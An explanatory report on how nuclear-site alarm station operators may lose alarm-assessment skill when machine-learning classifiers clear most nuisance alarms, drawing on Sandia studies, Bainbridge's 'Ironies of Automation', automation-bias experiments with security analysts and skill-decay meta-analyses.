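# Loss of alarm assessment skill when classifiers handle most security alarms

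## What alarm operators judge, and what a classifier takes over

Nuclear power plants and other sites that hold nuclear material are surrounded by rings of sensors, including radars, microwave beams, buried cables, vibration detectors on fences, and cameras that detect motion. When a sensor detects something, an alarm appears in the central alarm station, where operators watch the alarms and camera views and send out guards. Most alarms have harmless causes, so operators have to work out what caused each one to judge whether it is a threat, a task called alarm assessment.

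Software can now do much of this assessment. An alarm classifier is a program, usually trained by machine learning, that labels alarms and in some designs discards the harmless ones before an operator sees them. This spares operators a great deal of tedious work, but they also judge alarms less often, and people tend to get worse at things they stop doing, which psychologists call skill decay. Operators may still need the skill when the classifier fails or an intruder fools it. It therefore matters how fast the skill fades, which parts fade first, and how much practice would maintain it. Nobody appears to have measured this in alarm station operators, so the evidence has to come from research on memory, plant control rooms, aviation and medicine.

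### From sensor to response

Detecting an intruder takes two steps. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, calls them sensing and assessment in its design guidance for nuclear sites: a sensor generates an alarm, and then an operator decides whether an intrusion caused it. The chance of detection is the product of the two:

P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(assessment)

If the sensors pick up 95 percent of intruders and the operator recognises 80 percent of the resulting alarms as intrusions, the site detects 76 percent of intruders. If the operator attributes an intruder's alarm to a deer, that intruder counts as undetected even though the sensor picked them up.

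The US federal rule for power reactors, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires two continuously staffed alarm stations at each site. Each alarm must show its type and location, with video alongside. Operators must assess every alarm, start the response, and record each alarm, its cause and its outcome. *Intrusion Alarm Assessment*, a short guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists fairly simple means of assessment: cameras (ideally with instant replay of the moment the alarm tripped), officers in guard towers, and officers who go and look.

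In a security system, harmless alarms are either nuisance alarms, which have a real outside cause such as wind or an animal, or false alarms, which the equipment produces without any outside cause. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) cites the US design goal of no more than one of each per perimeter zone per day. Bad weather can push a site far beyond that. Russell, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops and tests security systems, shows a radar screen from a brief rain shower with about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one.

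### What the judgement consists of

In *Portable Intrusion Detection System Alarm Station Operator Interface Improvements*, another Sandia researcher, Speed (2019), used goal-directed task analysis to learn what operators need to know. In this method, an analyst interviews experienced people and breaks their job into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information needed for each decision. Her team interviewed two former Sandia operators, one who had gone on to train others in physical protection and one who had also been a supervisor.

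An operator's central decision is whether an alarm is planned (a sensor test, for example), a nuisance alarm, a false alarm or a threat. Analysts who use this method usually leave out questions with such short answers because those answers tend to be obvious. Speed kept this question because operators have to piece together scattered information to answer it. They draw on many things, but three seem to make up most of the skill.

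One part of the judgment is knowing what is normal for the site. The operators wanted to know the usual patterns of activity in and around it, which nuisance alarms were common, how reliable the sensor was and what else was happening that day. An alarm that would cause concern at one fence is routine at another that foxes cross every evening.

Operators also judge whether the weather could have set off the type of sensor in alarm. They consider wind speed and direction, rain, ice, snow, lightning and the time of year, along with how present conditions affect that sensor and which other sensors the same conditions would not affect. This takes some knowledge of physics. According to the IAEA, wind sets off vibration sensors on fences and also disturbs buried seismic sensors, because fences, poles and trees carry its energy into the ground. In a gale, alarms from both sensors are therefore hardly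 better evidence of an intruder than an alarm from one. An operator who doesn't know this will take them as confirmation of each other.

The third is whether successive alarms form a credible path towards something worth attacking. *Human Factors in Security*, a conference paper by Speed, Woo and colleagues on the same project, describes the patterns. Rain and wind should produce alarms scattered at random in place and time. An animal that has got in leaves a wandering track, while a person with a purpose heads for the target. The operator can't see these patterns in a single alarm, so has to remember the last several.

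These judgments are harder when someone is trying to deceive the operator. Speed notes that an attacker may wait for wind and use the noise as cover. The NRC warns of camouflage, shadows and "alarm stacking", or setting off many alarms in a short time. Speed also describes real attacks as "exceedingly rare", and most operators will never see one. They learn about threats from training and from long experience with harmless events.

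The two operators did not entirely agree about what mattered. When each picked the 15 items most worth putting on a screen, only six appeared on both lists. One operator ranked the sequence of events around an alarm third and the surrounding area fourth, while the other ranked the type of sensor second and its detection field third. Neither list included knowledge of which nuisance alarms are normal, probably because the question was about screens. A display can show the wind speed, but an operator learns what is ordinary at the north fence by seeing a great many alarms there. If this explanation is right, that knowledge is also the part of the skill that depends most on continued exposure to alarms.

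This evidence is thin because it is two people's account of their own expertise, from one laboratory, gathered to improve an interface. Speed did not test whether operators who knew more about weather judged alarms better. But the account is a reasonable description of the skill operators could lose.

### Three ways to use a classifier

How much practice an operator loses depends on where designers place the classifier. Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues noted in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning* that nuisance and false alarms often overwhelm operators and that designers had rarely used deep learning to reduce them. Designers who want to use it can choose among three arrangements.

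When the classifier only advises, every alarm still reaches the operator, with a label such as "animal, 93 percent". The operator makes as many judgements as before, but the kind of judgement may change, because an operator who reads the label before looking at the video is checking an answer rather than working one out.

A classifier can rank alarms so that the most likely threats come up first in the queue. Speed proposed a version of this in which people do the sorting. The site's procedures required operators to acknowledge every alarm and classify its cause through a series of menus. When an engineer tripped sensors about every five seconds, even the interface's lead developer could not keep up. Speed's team suggested that one operator press KEEP to send an alarm to a colleague who was building up the overall picture, or DEFER to put it aside for classification later. If software did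 the deferring, operators would still judge the harmless alarms, but later, in batches and without time pressure.

A classifier can also clear alarms without showing them to the operator. Sandia's deliberate motion analytics, the subject of Russell's plan, works this way. It combines detections from several kinds of sensor, such as radar, laser ranging and video, to work out the position, speed and direction of whatever is moving. It declares an alarm only when a track shows deliberate motion towards the site. A camera then turns to the spot to show the operator what is there. In a slide presentation, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) described a day with a rain storm on which radar and video produced about 5,000 alarms and the combined system produced no nuisance alarms. The system was still in development in 2025, and Russell planned tests in which teams would try to get past it.

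Clearing alarms unseen changes the detection formula, because an intruder's alarm now has to survive the classifier before anyone can assess it:

P(detection) = P(sensing) × P(classifier passes the alarm on) × P(assessment)

With the earlier figures and a classifier that passes on 98 percent of real intrusions, detection slips from 76 percent to about 74 percent if the operator still recognises 80 percent of the intrusions passed on. It rises to about 84 percent if the operator, with fewer rain alarms to handle, recognises 90 percent, and falls to about 56 percent if the operator is out of practice and recognises only 60 percent. The figures are invented, but they show that detection depends on how well the operator judges the remaining alarms as well as on the quality of the classifier. They apply only while the classifier is working. When it is off, every alarm immediately goes back to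 the operator.

### How much practice disappears

A hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. An operator who receives 100 alarms a shift and works 15 shifts a month makes 1,500 assessments a month. If a classifier clears 95 percent of the alarms unseen, 75 assessments remain, or five a shift. (A hundred alarms is not an outlandish number. A perimeter of 50 zones that ran exactly at the US design goal for nuisance and false alarms would generate that many every day.)

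The drop is most serious for unusual causes. Suppose ice on a particular fence causes one alarm in a hundred. Before the classifier, the operator would see such an alarm about every two days. Afterwards, if the software clears all causes at the same rate, the operator would see one about every 40 days. Memory researchers call the time between the last practice and the test the retention interval, and here it has grown twentyfold. Because ice is seasonal, the real gap could last from one winter to the next.

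However, the figure of 1,500 may overstate how much practice operators get without a classifier, because they may not carefully judge every alarm on the screen. Russell thinks it unrealistic to expect an operator to find the one real intruder among a hundred rain alarms, and someone who clicks through the other ninety-nine is probably learning very little. Speed worried about operators who habitually dismiss alarms without properly judging them. So some of the alarms a classifier removes would have given operators poor practice or none. The 75 alarms that get through may also be the difficult ones, and at five a shift, operators have time to think about each.

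However, the classifier removes the ordinary alarms, and an operator who no longer sees what the north fence does in an ordinary westerly wind has less to compare a strange alarm with. It is still unclear whether 75 hard cases teach more than 1,500 mostly easy ones, and the answer may well differ between the parts of the skill.

### Bainbridge's argument

The general worry is more than forty years old. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the control of industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automation can remove the practice its human backup depends on.

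Her reasoning starts with how designers divide the work. They automate what they can specify and leave the rest to people, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Operators lose the fine timing of manual control, and their knowledge becomes harder to retrieve because retrieval from long-term memory depends on how often they use it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, because people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and finding out whether they were right. Yet operators have to step in when conditions are abnormal, which is when they need to be more skilled than usual. The irony is that better automation gives operators less practice, so a company may have to spend more on training them.

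She also noted that the operators of automated plants in her day had once run them manually, and relied on skills that their successors would never acquire. In an alarm station, this would make the first years with a classifier look better than the later ones, because the first operators would have learned to assess alarms without it, and those hired afterwards would never have had that skill.

Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies rather directly to alarm assessment, but the part about manual control hardly does, since assessing an alarm involves no delicate steering. Bainbridge allowed for an exception where alarms are frequent throughout the day, because operators then get plenty of experience as part of their normal work. Nuisance alarms give alarm station operators this experience, even though everyone would like to be rid of them. When a classifier clears these alarms without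 operators seeing them, the exception no longer applies.

Bainbridge's paper does not measure the loss. She cited studies in which experienced process operators controlled a plant more smoothly than inexperienced ones, and inferred that an experienced operator without practice would slide back towards the beginner's level. That is plausible, but the studies did not track the same people over time, and her argument does not establish how fast skill declines. Recent writers on AI have made much the same argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), also a position paper, argues that prolonged use of AI systems wears down the abilities people need to supervise them, and asks employers to rotate staff and preserve their skills.

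### Skill decay and the failures that resemble it

An operator who misses an intruder after months of working with a classifier may have lost skill, but there are at least three other possible causes, and they have different remedies.

Skill decay is the loss of the trained ability itself. For example, an operator might once have been able to tell, from the order in which three fence sensors tripped, whether a gust had run along the fence or someone was climbing it. After a year in which software cleared nearly all the fence alarms, she can't tell from the same sequence, even though she is rested, knows what the weather is doing and has as long as she likes. Measuring her unaided performance, with the classifier switched off, and comparing it with what she could do before would show this loss.

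Losing skill is different from losing situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Suppose the classifier crashes during a storm and a skilled operator takes over. He does not know that zone 12 has been tripping since the wind changed, or that an animal got in an hour ago, because the software was handling those alarms, so he sends guards to the wrong place. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran processes by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the state of the plant. Time and a good briefing restore situation awareness but not a lost skill.

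Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. For example, the classifier labels an alarm "deer", the video shows something low and indistinct by the fence, and the operator closes the alarm. She would have sent someone to look if she had seen the same video without the label, so she still has the skill but didn't use it. Mitchell and colleagues mention a related effect, anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. One way to deal with both would be to hide the label until the operator has answered.

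Operators can also miss things because their attention fades. Bainbridge, citing wartime and post-war research on watchkeeping, wrote that people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for about half an hour at most. An operator forty minutes into a silent night shift may fail to notice a figure crossing the edge of a camera view. A break would help him where a training course would not. Classifiers probably make this problem worse because fewer alarms reach the operator during shifts that are already quiet.

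Researchers often use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the poor performance of people who must take over from automation they were only watching. The term covers both lost awareness of the situation and lost skill, which makes it hard to use as evidence of skill loss alone. If people in an experiment do badly right after a takeover, the result may show nothing about skill loss if they had no chance to catch up on the situation first.

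### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of real threats that the operator calls threats. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the operator calls threats. (As in detection tests, a false alarm here is the person's mistake, not an equipment fault.) Neither rate is much use alone for judging whether an operator has got worse. For example, an operator who sends guards to every alarm has a perfect hit rate without any skill at telling threats from harmless cases.

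Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two. It measures how well someone tells threats from non-threats, separately from how ready they are to call something a threat. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means guessing, and higher values mean that the person separates the two kinds of case more cleanly. The simple formula assumes that threats and harmless cases vary equally in how threatening they look, which is only roughly true of most real tasks.

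Suppose an operator starts with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, which gives a d′ of 2. (Real operators would need a far lower false-alarm rate; at 1,500 alarms a month, 16 percent would mean mistaking about 240 harmless alarms for threats.) A year later, the hit rate has dropped to 69 percent. If the false-alarm rate has fallen to 7 percent, d′ is still about 2, and the operator has only become more reluctant to call a threat. If the false-alarm rate has risen to 31 percent, d′ has halved to 1, and the operator has lost some of the ability to tell intruders from harmless causes such as weather. The site misses just as many intruders in both cases, but practice at telling the two apart helps only if the operator has lost ability. Because real attacks are so rare, a site can find out which change has occurred only by staging attacks.

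## What has been studied in alarm stations

No published study appears to have tested how well operators at nuclear sites, other guarded sites or cyber security operations centres assess alarms without a classifier, both before it was introduced and after months of using it. Such a study would have the same operators judge a set of staged or recorded alarms twice. It would also include a comparison group that kept working by hand, because scores can change when people get bored or take a test a second time. Some sites may hold such results privately, since they have good reasons not to publish how well their guards perform.

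### Cyber security analysts working with AI

The closest research is in cyber security. An analyst in an operations centre does much the same job as an alarm station operator, but with alerts from a computer network instead of alarms from a fence. Most alerts are harmless, and the analyst has to find the ones that aren't.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the operations centre of a large university. Two of the researchers worked shifts there as analysts and built an AI assistant, the Companion, which looks up the evidence on an alert and drafts a report. The analyst still makes the decision. Six experienced analysts used the Companion during the last months of the study, and the researchers examined 108 alerts that the analysts ran through it.

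The analysts kept some or all of the Companion's text in 98 cases but agreed with its verdict in only 72. Much of the disagreement concerned the 40 alerts that the Companion called uncertain, 26 of which the analysts closed as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved one kind of connection that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The researchers wrote that these alerts were settled by "a base rate that lives in the analyst's head", which none of the Companion's tools contained. An alarm operator's sense of what is normal for the north fence is the same kind of knowledge.

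These analysts had at least six months' experience in the centre, much of it from before the Companion existed. Bainbridge's worry that successors never learn the manual skill would soon apply here, because student analysts stay for only one or two years. Newcomers might pick up the same knowledge by reading the Companion's drafts, but nobody has checked whether they do.

The analysts quickly came to rely on the Companion. They ran nearly half of the centre's alerts through it in the last four weeks, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When it was down for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back. This is evidence of a habit, which analysts can form without losing the skill. Banstola and colleagues did not retest anyone without the Companion. They also lacked a good baseline. No system recorded when an analyst started on an alert by hand, so they used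 the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. Comparing the analysts' decisions on maintenance days with their decisions before the Companion arrived would have been a crude test of skill loss.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, reports a controlled experiment on a Microsoft product. He had 167 professional analysts each sort 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, another saw an AI agent's verdicts, and a third got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing it. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those working unaided.

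Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed more threats mainly because they had become reluctant to call an email malicious once the agent had cleared it. When the agent had rightly cleared an email, they called it malicious 14 percent of the time, against 35 percent for the unaided group. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 1.2 with the verdicts and 1.3 without them, so the analysts who saw the verdicts could tell threats from harmless emails almost as well as the others. The calculation is rough because it pools many people who each saw one planted threat. Part of the reluctance may have come from the order of their queue, which put all the other malicious emails first. The reluctance appeared within a single sitting, far too soon for a skill to fade, so automation bias explains it better than a loss of skill.

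In Bono's results, analysts in their first year caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their day sorting reported emails. If he is right, people who had largely stopped doing the task were worse at it than near-beginners who did it daily, as would be expected if skills decay without practice. But his explanation is a guess, and the junior analysts may just have been more willing to call an email malicious.

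The product clears the emails it judges harmless before an analyst sees them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent's clearances, so showing them these emails takes time and catches little. Of the 93 emails in his original sample, 82 were harmless, so if the agent made no mistakes, an analyst would see only 11. A single-sitting experiment can't show how months of this would affect the analyst's judgement. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, an article about another vendor's AI, has the same limitation. Analysts using that product reached the right conclusion 97 percent of the time in one scenario and 85 percent in another, compared with 68 and 63 percent for analysts working by hand. Neither group had grown used to an aid and then lost it.

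### Classifiers at nuclear perimeters in 2025 and 2026

Few operators at nuclear sites may have worked with a classifier for long. Most publications from laboratories and governments cover deliberate motion analytics, the Sandia system that raises an alarm only for purposeful movement. In *Detecting Waterborne Threats*, a Sandia presentation, Pickrell (2025) describes it as using "a form of AI". According to Russell, Sandia discussed its test results with the NRC in July 2024, and the regulator wanted to see a vulnerability assessment. Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, reports that as of April 2026 the assessment was due to finish in June, the regulator had not yet accepted the system, and Sandia expected to complete commercialisation in September 2028.

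Sandia National Laboratories tested the system in a 15-day trial at Waterford III, a working power plant, in August 2022. The radar produced thousands of nuisance alarms from rain and hundreds from birds. After filtering, none remained from rain and fewer than one a day from birds. The trial took place beyond the plant's existing line of perimeter sensors, so the plant's operators presumably went on assessing their usual alarms. If they had relied on the filtered system, they would have seen at least a dozen fewer bird alarms a day and lost most of their chances to learn what birds look like on its screen.

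Other projects are also at the testing stage. *Sandia and Aeva evaluate intrusion detection system* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that Sandia finished a first evaluation of a new laser-ranging sensor in 2025 and planned to test it next at a reactor site. One vendor, FFT, claims to be further along. *How Texas Corrections Facilities Can Reduce Nuisance Alarms with Deep Learning Security* lists a nuclear plant in North America among the sites FFT's technology protects. The company does not name the plant or explain what its operators see, and no independent source confirms the claim. Still, it would be rash to conclude that no nuclear site uses a classifier.

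Sites have a strong financial reason to adopt classifiers. Russell estimates that a perimeter designed around Sandia's system would cost 40 percent less than a traditional one. He judges the system by how reliably it senses intruders and how many nuisance alarms it produces. In one series of tests, it detected all 140 simulated intruders. These measures are sensible, but they don't cover the performance of the person at the console. Speed and colleagues complained in 2018 that evaluations of security systems often stop at such measures, and little seems to have changed since. Sites that plan to buy a classifier in 2028 still have time to measure their operators' performance first.

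### Sandia's rare-target experiment

If operators judge fewer harmless alarms, they may also become better at spotting a real one. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Speed and colleagues ran a pilot experiment to find out how large the effect might be for something as rare as an attack on a guarded site.

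Their subjects were student interns, who looked for a perfect letter T among Ls and misshapen Ts. Each intern did 1,000 trials, which took about two and a half hours with two short breaks. The researchers divided the interns into four groups, for whom a target appeared in one trial in 2, one in 10, one in 100 or one in 1,000. The last trial always contained a target, and for the rarest condition it was the only one. Of the 13 people in that condition, one found it. (The paper elsewhere gives the number as 14, as does Speed, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, a slide presentation with slightly more subjects.)

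Speed and colleagues concluded that making operators clear every alarm "may actually be harmful" to detection when harmless alarms greatly outnumber real ones. In another passage they say it is harmful, without the "may". If they are right, an alarm classifier could improve detection by removing work that trains operators to expect alarms to be harmless.

The pilot can't support the stronger version. The task was hard for everyone, partly because each trial ended after seven seconds. According to the slides, even people who saw a target in half of their trials found only about half of the targets. Most people missed the target on the last trial, however many they had seen before. Nobody in the one-in-10 group found it, which the researchers could not explain, and in the remaining two groups 29 and 36 percent did. The gap between one success in 13 and the best group's five in 14 could be due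 to chance. Fisher's exact test (a standard check for small samples) shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

The slides also show part of the reason people missed targets. Subjects in every group leaned strongly towards answering "no target" and rarely reported a target that wasn't there. This reluctance is different from skill decay, which a one-afternoon experiment could not have measured.

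A second experiment was closer to the real job. In *Characterizing Human Performance*, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) showed people 1,000 simulated alarms at an imaginary site, each with short video clips from before and after the alarm. Birds, other animals and weather caused the harmless alarms. The researchers wanted to test security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, and they had results from just 12 people across the four conditions. The attacks were too easy to spot. People's leaning towards "no threat" still followed the expected pattern, but the support is weak because there were only about three people per condition.

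The conclusion that long runs of harmless alarms do little for vigilance is still plausible, because it agrees with the larger body of research on rare targets that prompted the pilot. It gives reason to doubt that a site could keep its operators vigilant merely by switching off the classifier and showing them the rain alarms again. None of the four groups had short practice sets with many more threats and the correct answer after each judgement, so their results don't show whether such practice would help. People who saw 500 targets scored poorly, which suggests that frequent threats are not enough by themselves, at least when the task is hard and time is short.

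Searching for a T also leaves out the main benefit that harmless alarms might have, which is what they teach the operator. An operator who properly examines a thousand wind alarms can learn how a particular fence behaves in wind, but a thousand displays without a T teach nothing useful about the next one. The experiment therefore captures the demand that harmless alarms place on attention but not this benefit. Speed and colleagues did warn that operators who are shown only the alarms from actual attacks "may never actually see an alarm".

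### The Y-12 break-in

People who handle many alarms can misjudge them, as a break-in at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee showed. The US government processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons at the site. On 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear protesters got through the fences and defaced the building that houses the highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded.

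The guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another was using a camera that showed the trespassers but did not notice them. Officers who heard hammering on the outside wall took it for maintenance work. They told the inspectors that workers often appeared after dark without warning, although site officials said there was an approval process that involved the guard force.

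These mistakes look like the bias towards "no threat" seen in Sandia's experiments. A senior official told the inspectors that false alarms and overuse of stopgaps, such as sending officers to cover for broken equipment, may have made the guards complacent. In the case of the hammering, the officers did use their knowledge of what was normal. Night-time noise usually meant maintenance, so they stopped looking for another explanation. Knowing the usual causes helps only if the operator also checks whether the usual cause fits this time.

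None of this is evidence of skill decay caused by automation. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General mentions no alarm classifier, and the false alarms suggest that officers had many alarms to assess, whereas a classifier would leave them few. Nobody had measured how well these officers judged alarms in earlier years, so no decline has been established. The two who misjudged the alarms were at guard posts, not alarm station consoles. Much else had also gone wrong: equipment was waiting for repair, officers did not hear about outages at the start of a shift, and one contractor ran the security equipment while another employed the guards.

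The Y-12 break-in weakens the idea that a steady supply of alarms is enough to preserve good judgement. The guards there had that supply, but they seem to have practised dismissing alarms rather than assessing them.

The government then lost an opportunity to measure the guards' ability. A month after the break-in, the Energy Department began an inspection that included tests of their knowledge and skills. According to Security Magazine, the test questions had circulated widely among the officers, which would have made good scores hard to interpret. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* followed in October 2012.

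### Knowing what is normal and recognising an intrusion

To assess alarms, an operator must know what harmless alarms look like at the site and be able to recognise an intrusion. Operators learn a lot about harmless alarms from live work but hardly anything about intrusions. If, for illustration, one alarm in a million came from an intruder, an operator who assessed 1,500 alarms a month would meet an intruder about once in 55 years.

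Adding a classifier that clears 95 percent of the harmless alarms and passes on 98 percent of the intrusions would greatly raise the proportion of intrusions among the remaining alarms, to about one in 50,000. The operator would still meet an intruder only about once in 55 years, because the classifier removes harmless alarms without adding attacks. The operator would lose most of the practice in knowing what is normal but almost none in recognising intruders, because real alarms provided so little of it that operators always depended on exercises.

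The cyber security findings therefore apply only partly to alarm stations. About 12 percent of the reported emails in Bono's sample were malicious, so an analyst whose software clears the harmless ones still sees real threats every week. An alarm station operator with a similar classifier sees few ordinary alarms and no real threats. Even if analysts kept their skill when using such software, alarm operators might not.

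Operators get a little experience of intruder-like alarms outside formal exercises. Sensor tests set them off, and employees or contractors sometimes do too. But operators often know about a test in advance, and then it gives them little practice in working out what caused the alarm.

The two abilities also depend on each other. Analysts at the university's operations centre could close a strange-looking alert because they knew it was normal there. An operator without that knowledge may send guards to investigate every unfamiliar pattern, or may give up and attribute them all to weather. Exercises containing only attacks may not correct this weakness, since operators who know that every alarm is an attack never have to distinguish attacks from alarms caused by wind.

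A classifier can also make exercises less useful. If it passes on only movement that looks deliberate, a staged intruder reaches the operator already marked as suspicious, and the operator practises confirming the classifier's output. When the classifier fails, a real intruder's alarm would arrive unmarked among alarms caused by rain, and the operator would have to pick it out without recent practice at assessing either kind of alarm.

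## How fast unused skills fade in retention studies

Psychologists have measured how other skills fade for more than a century. Tatel's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, pools hundreds of these studies and describes some of the earliest. The researcher Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days and compared the two learning curves. Another researcher, Hill, went back to typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies usually started again below their old level but regained it faster than they had first reached it.

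### Train, stop and test again

In most later studies, people train on a task and take a test at the end. They then go without practice for a retention interval of days, months or occasionally years, and take the test again. The drop in score is the measure of how much skill they lost.

A retention test can understate how much skill has faded, because taking the test is also practice. Suppose an operator judged 90 percent of recorded alarms correctly at the end of training. A year later, she takes a test of 40 alarms that gives the correct answer after each one. She gets 6 of the first ten right, then 8, 9 and 9 in the next three sets of ten. Her overall score of 80 percent suggests that she lost 10 percentage points, but on the first ten alarms she had lost 30. If a classifier fails while someone is climbing the fence, the site depends on how well she does on those first alarms.

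Tatel thinks published losses are too small because people relearn during the retest. The dissertation counts only the first attempt at the retest where possible, but many studies report a single score for the whole session. In 378 of the 1,352 results, people did better after the break than before it, and 122 of those results came from breaks of more than a week. Relearning during the retest probably explains some of these improvements. Others may come from practice the researchers didn't know about, as when medical students had access to a simulator between tests.

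An operator who has lost some skill may still get the right answers by taking longer over each one, so a retest needs to record her time as well as her score.

### Losses across many kinds of task

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles. They expressed each loss as an effect size, written d:

d = (average score at the retest − average score after training) / standard deviation

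The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ from one another. A d of −1 means that the average score has fallen by one standard deviation. According to the abstract, d went from −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year without use. With bell-shaped scores, a d of −1.4 means that the average person now scores lower than about 92 percent of people did at the end of training. (Arthur and colleagues write instead that the average person performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level. That does not follow from the figure and is probably a slip.)

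The effect size d is different from d′, which measures how well someone tells threats from harmless cases. Suppose a group of operators has an average d′ of 2.0 after training, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between operators, and a year later the average is 1.7. The effect size d is then −1, because the average fell by one standard deviation. For an operator with equal rates of missed threats and false alarms, this means recognising 80 percent of intrusions instead of 84. If the standard deviation had been 1.0, the same effect size would mean that the average d′ had halved to 1.0 and the hit rate had dropped to about 69 percent. Readers therefore need to know how much operators differ before they can convert an effect size into a number of missed intruders.

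The decline looks steady in the abstract's figures but is uneven in the full results. The table below compares the full results with Tatel's repeat of the analysis, which used studies published up to 1998 and kept only skills that involve movement. Tatel's column covers accuracy scores. The number of results behind each figure is in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: all skills | Tatel: skills involving movement |
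|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

In the first column, people lost about as much in a week as they did in six months to a year. The loss after more than a year is −1.27, not the −1.4 given in the abstract, and is based on only three results. Each row comes from different studies of different tasks, so the column does not show how any one skill fades, and people presumably did not regain their skill between the second week and the third month. Some of the studies that Arthur and colleagues included had people memorise nonsense syllables, and Tatel suspects that tasks like this account for much of the large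 loss in the first week.

Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and −0.75 for physical ones. The difference between accuracy (−1.00) and speed (−0.32) was larger. Alarm assessment is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters most, so both comparisons suggest a relatively large loss. They don't quite show that cognitive skills fade faster, because the averages cover all retention intervals and measure the amount of loss, not its rate.

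People lost slightly less skill when they had to recognise an answer (−0.85) than when they had to recall it (−0.96), which is mildly encouraging for alarm operators, whose job involves a lot of recognition. They lost far more when the conditions of the retest differed from those of training (−2.07) than when the conditions were the same (−0.94). The −2.07 figure is based on only four results, but if it is roughly right, an operator who learned from clips at a quiet desk could do much worse at the console in a storm with the classifier down.

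All of this evidence applies only indirectly to alarm assessment. Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the results. Arthur and colleagues also say that perceptual skills (telling things apart and classifying them by their perceivable properties) were not a primary focus.

### Loss per month

In a much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, Tatel and Ackerman (2025) pooled 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They fitted a line relating skill loss to months without regular use, rather than sorting the results into bands of time. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, about 13 months for speed, and about 11 months for scores that combined the two.

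If alarm assessment behaved like this, an operator could stay quick for some time after becoming less accurate, and a supervisor who watched only response times would miss the decline. But the difference in how fast speed and accuracy fade is less certain than the two half-loss figures suggest, because the margins of error for the monthly rates in the dissertation overlap, and the two sets of studies used different tasks with different gains from training.

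Tatel also looked for conditions that change the rate of loss:

- Accuracy on laboratory tasks fell faster than accuracy on real-world tasks, by an extra 0.11 standard deviations a month.
- People generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, although the evidence was patchy. Real-world tasks also tend to be more complex, so the two effects are hard to separate.
- When people had occasional chances to perform the task during the interval, their monthly loss of accuracy was smaller by 0.06. There was no clear benefit for speed.
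- People's scores held up better when their instructions matched what the researchers measured, such as being told to be accurate in a test of accuracy. Tatel doubts that this reflects a difference in skill, because instructions probably change how people trade speed for accuracy.

The third result is promising for operators who still see some alarms, since 0.06 is a large part of the average monthly loss of 0.08. But only about a tenth of the accuracy results involved chances to practice. These ranged from an earlier retest to access to a simulator, and nobody assigned them at random across the studies. The result also doesn't establish how many alarms would be enough to maintain the skill.

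The average rate is also a poor guide to any particular job. In the dissertation, the length of the break explained only about 14 percent of the variation between accuracy results, so two jobs with the same six-month gap could have very different losses.

### What might remain after a year

An operator might go a year between one winter's ice alarms and the next. If half the skill is lost by 6.5 months, the loss at 12 months depends on the shape of the decline.

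If decay is exponential, people lose the same proportion of what remains in each equal period. The share of the training gain left after t months is then

share left = 0.5^(t / 6.5)

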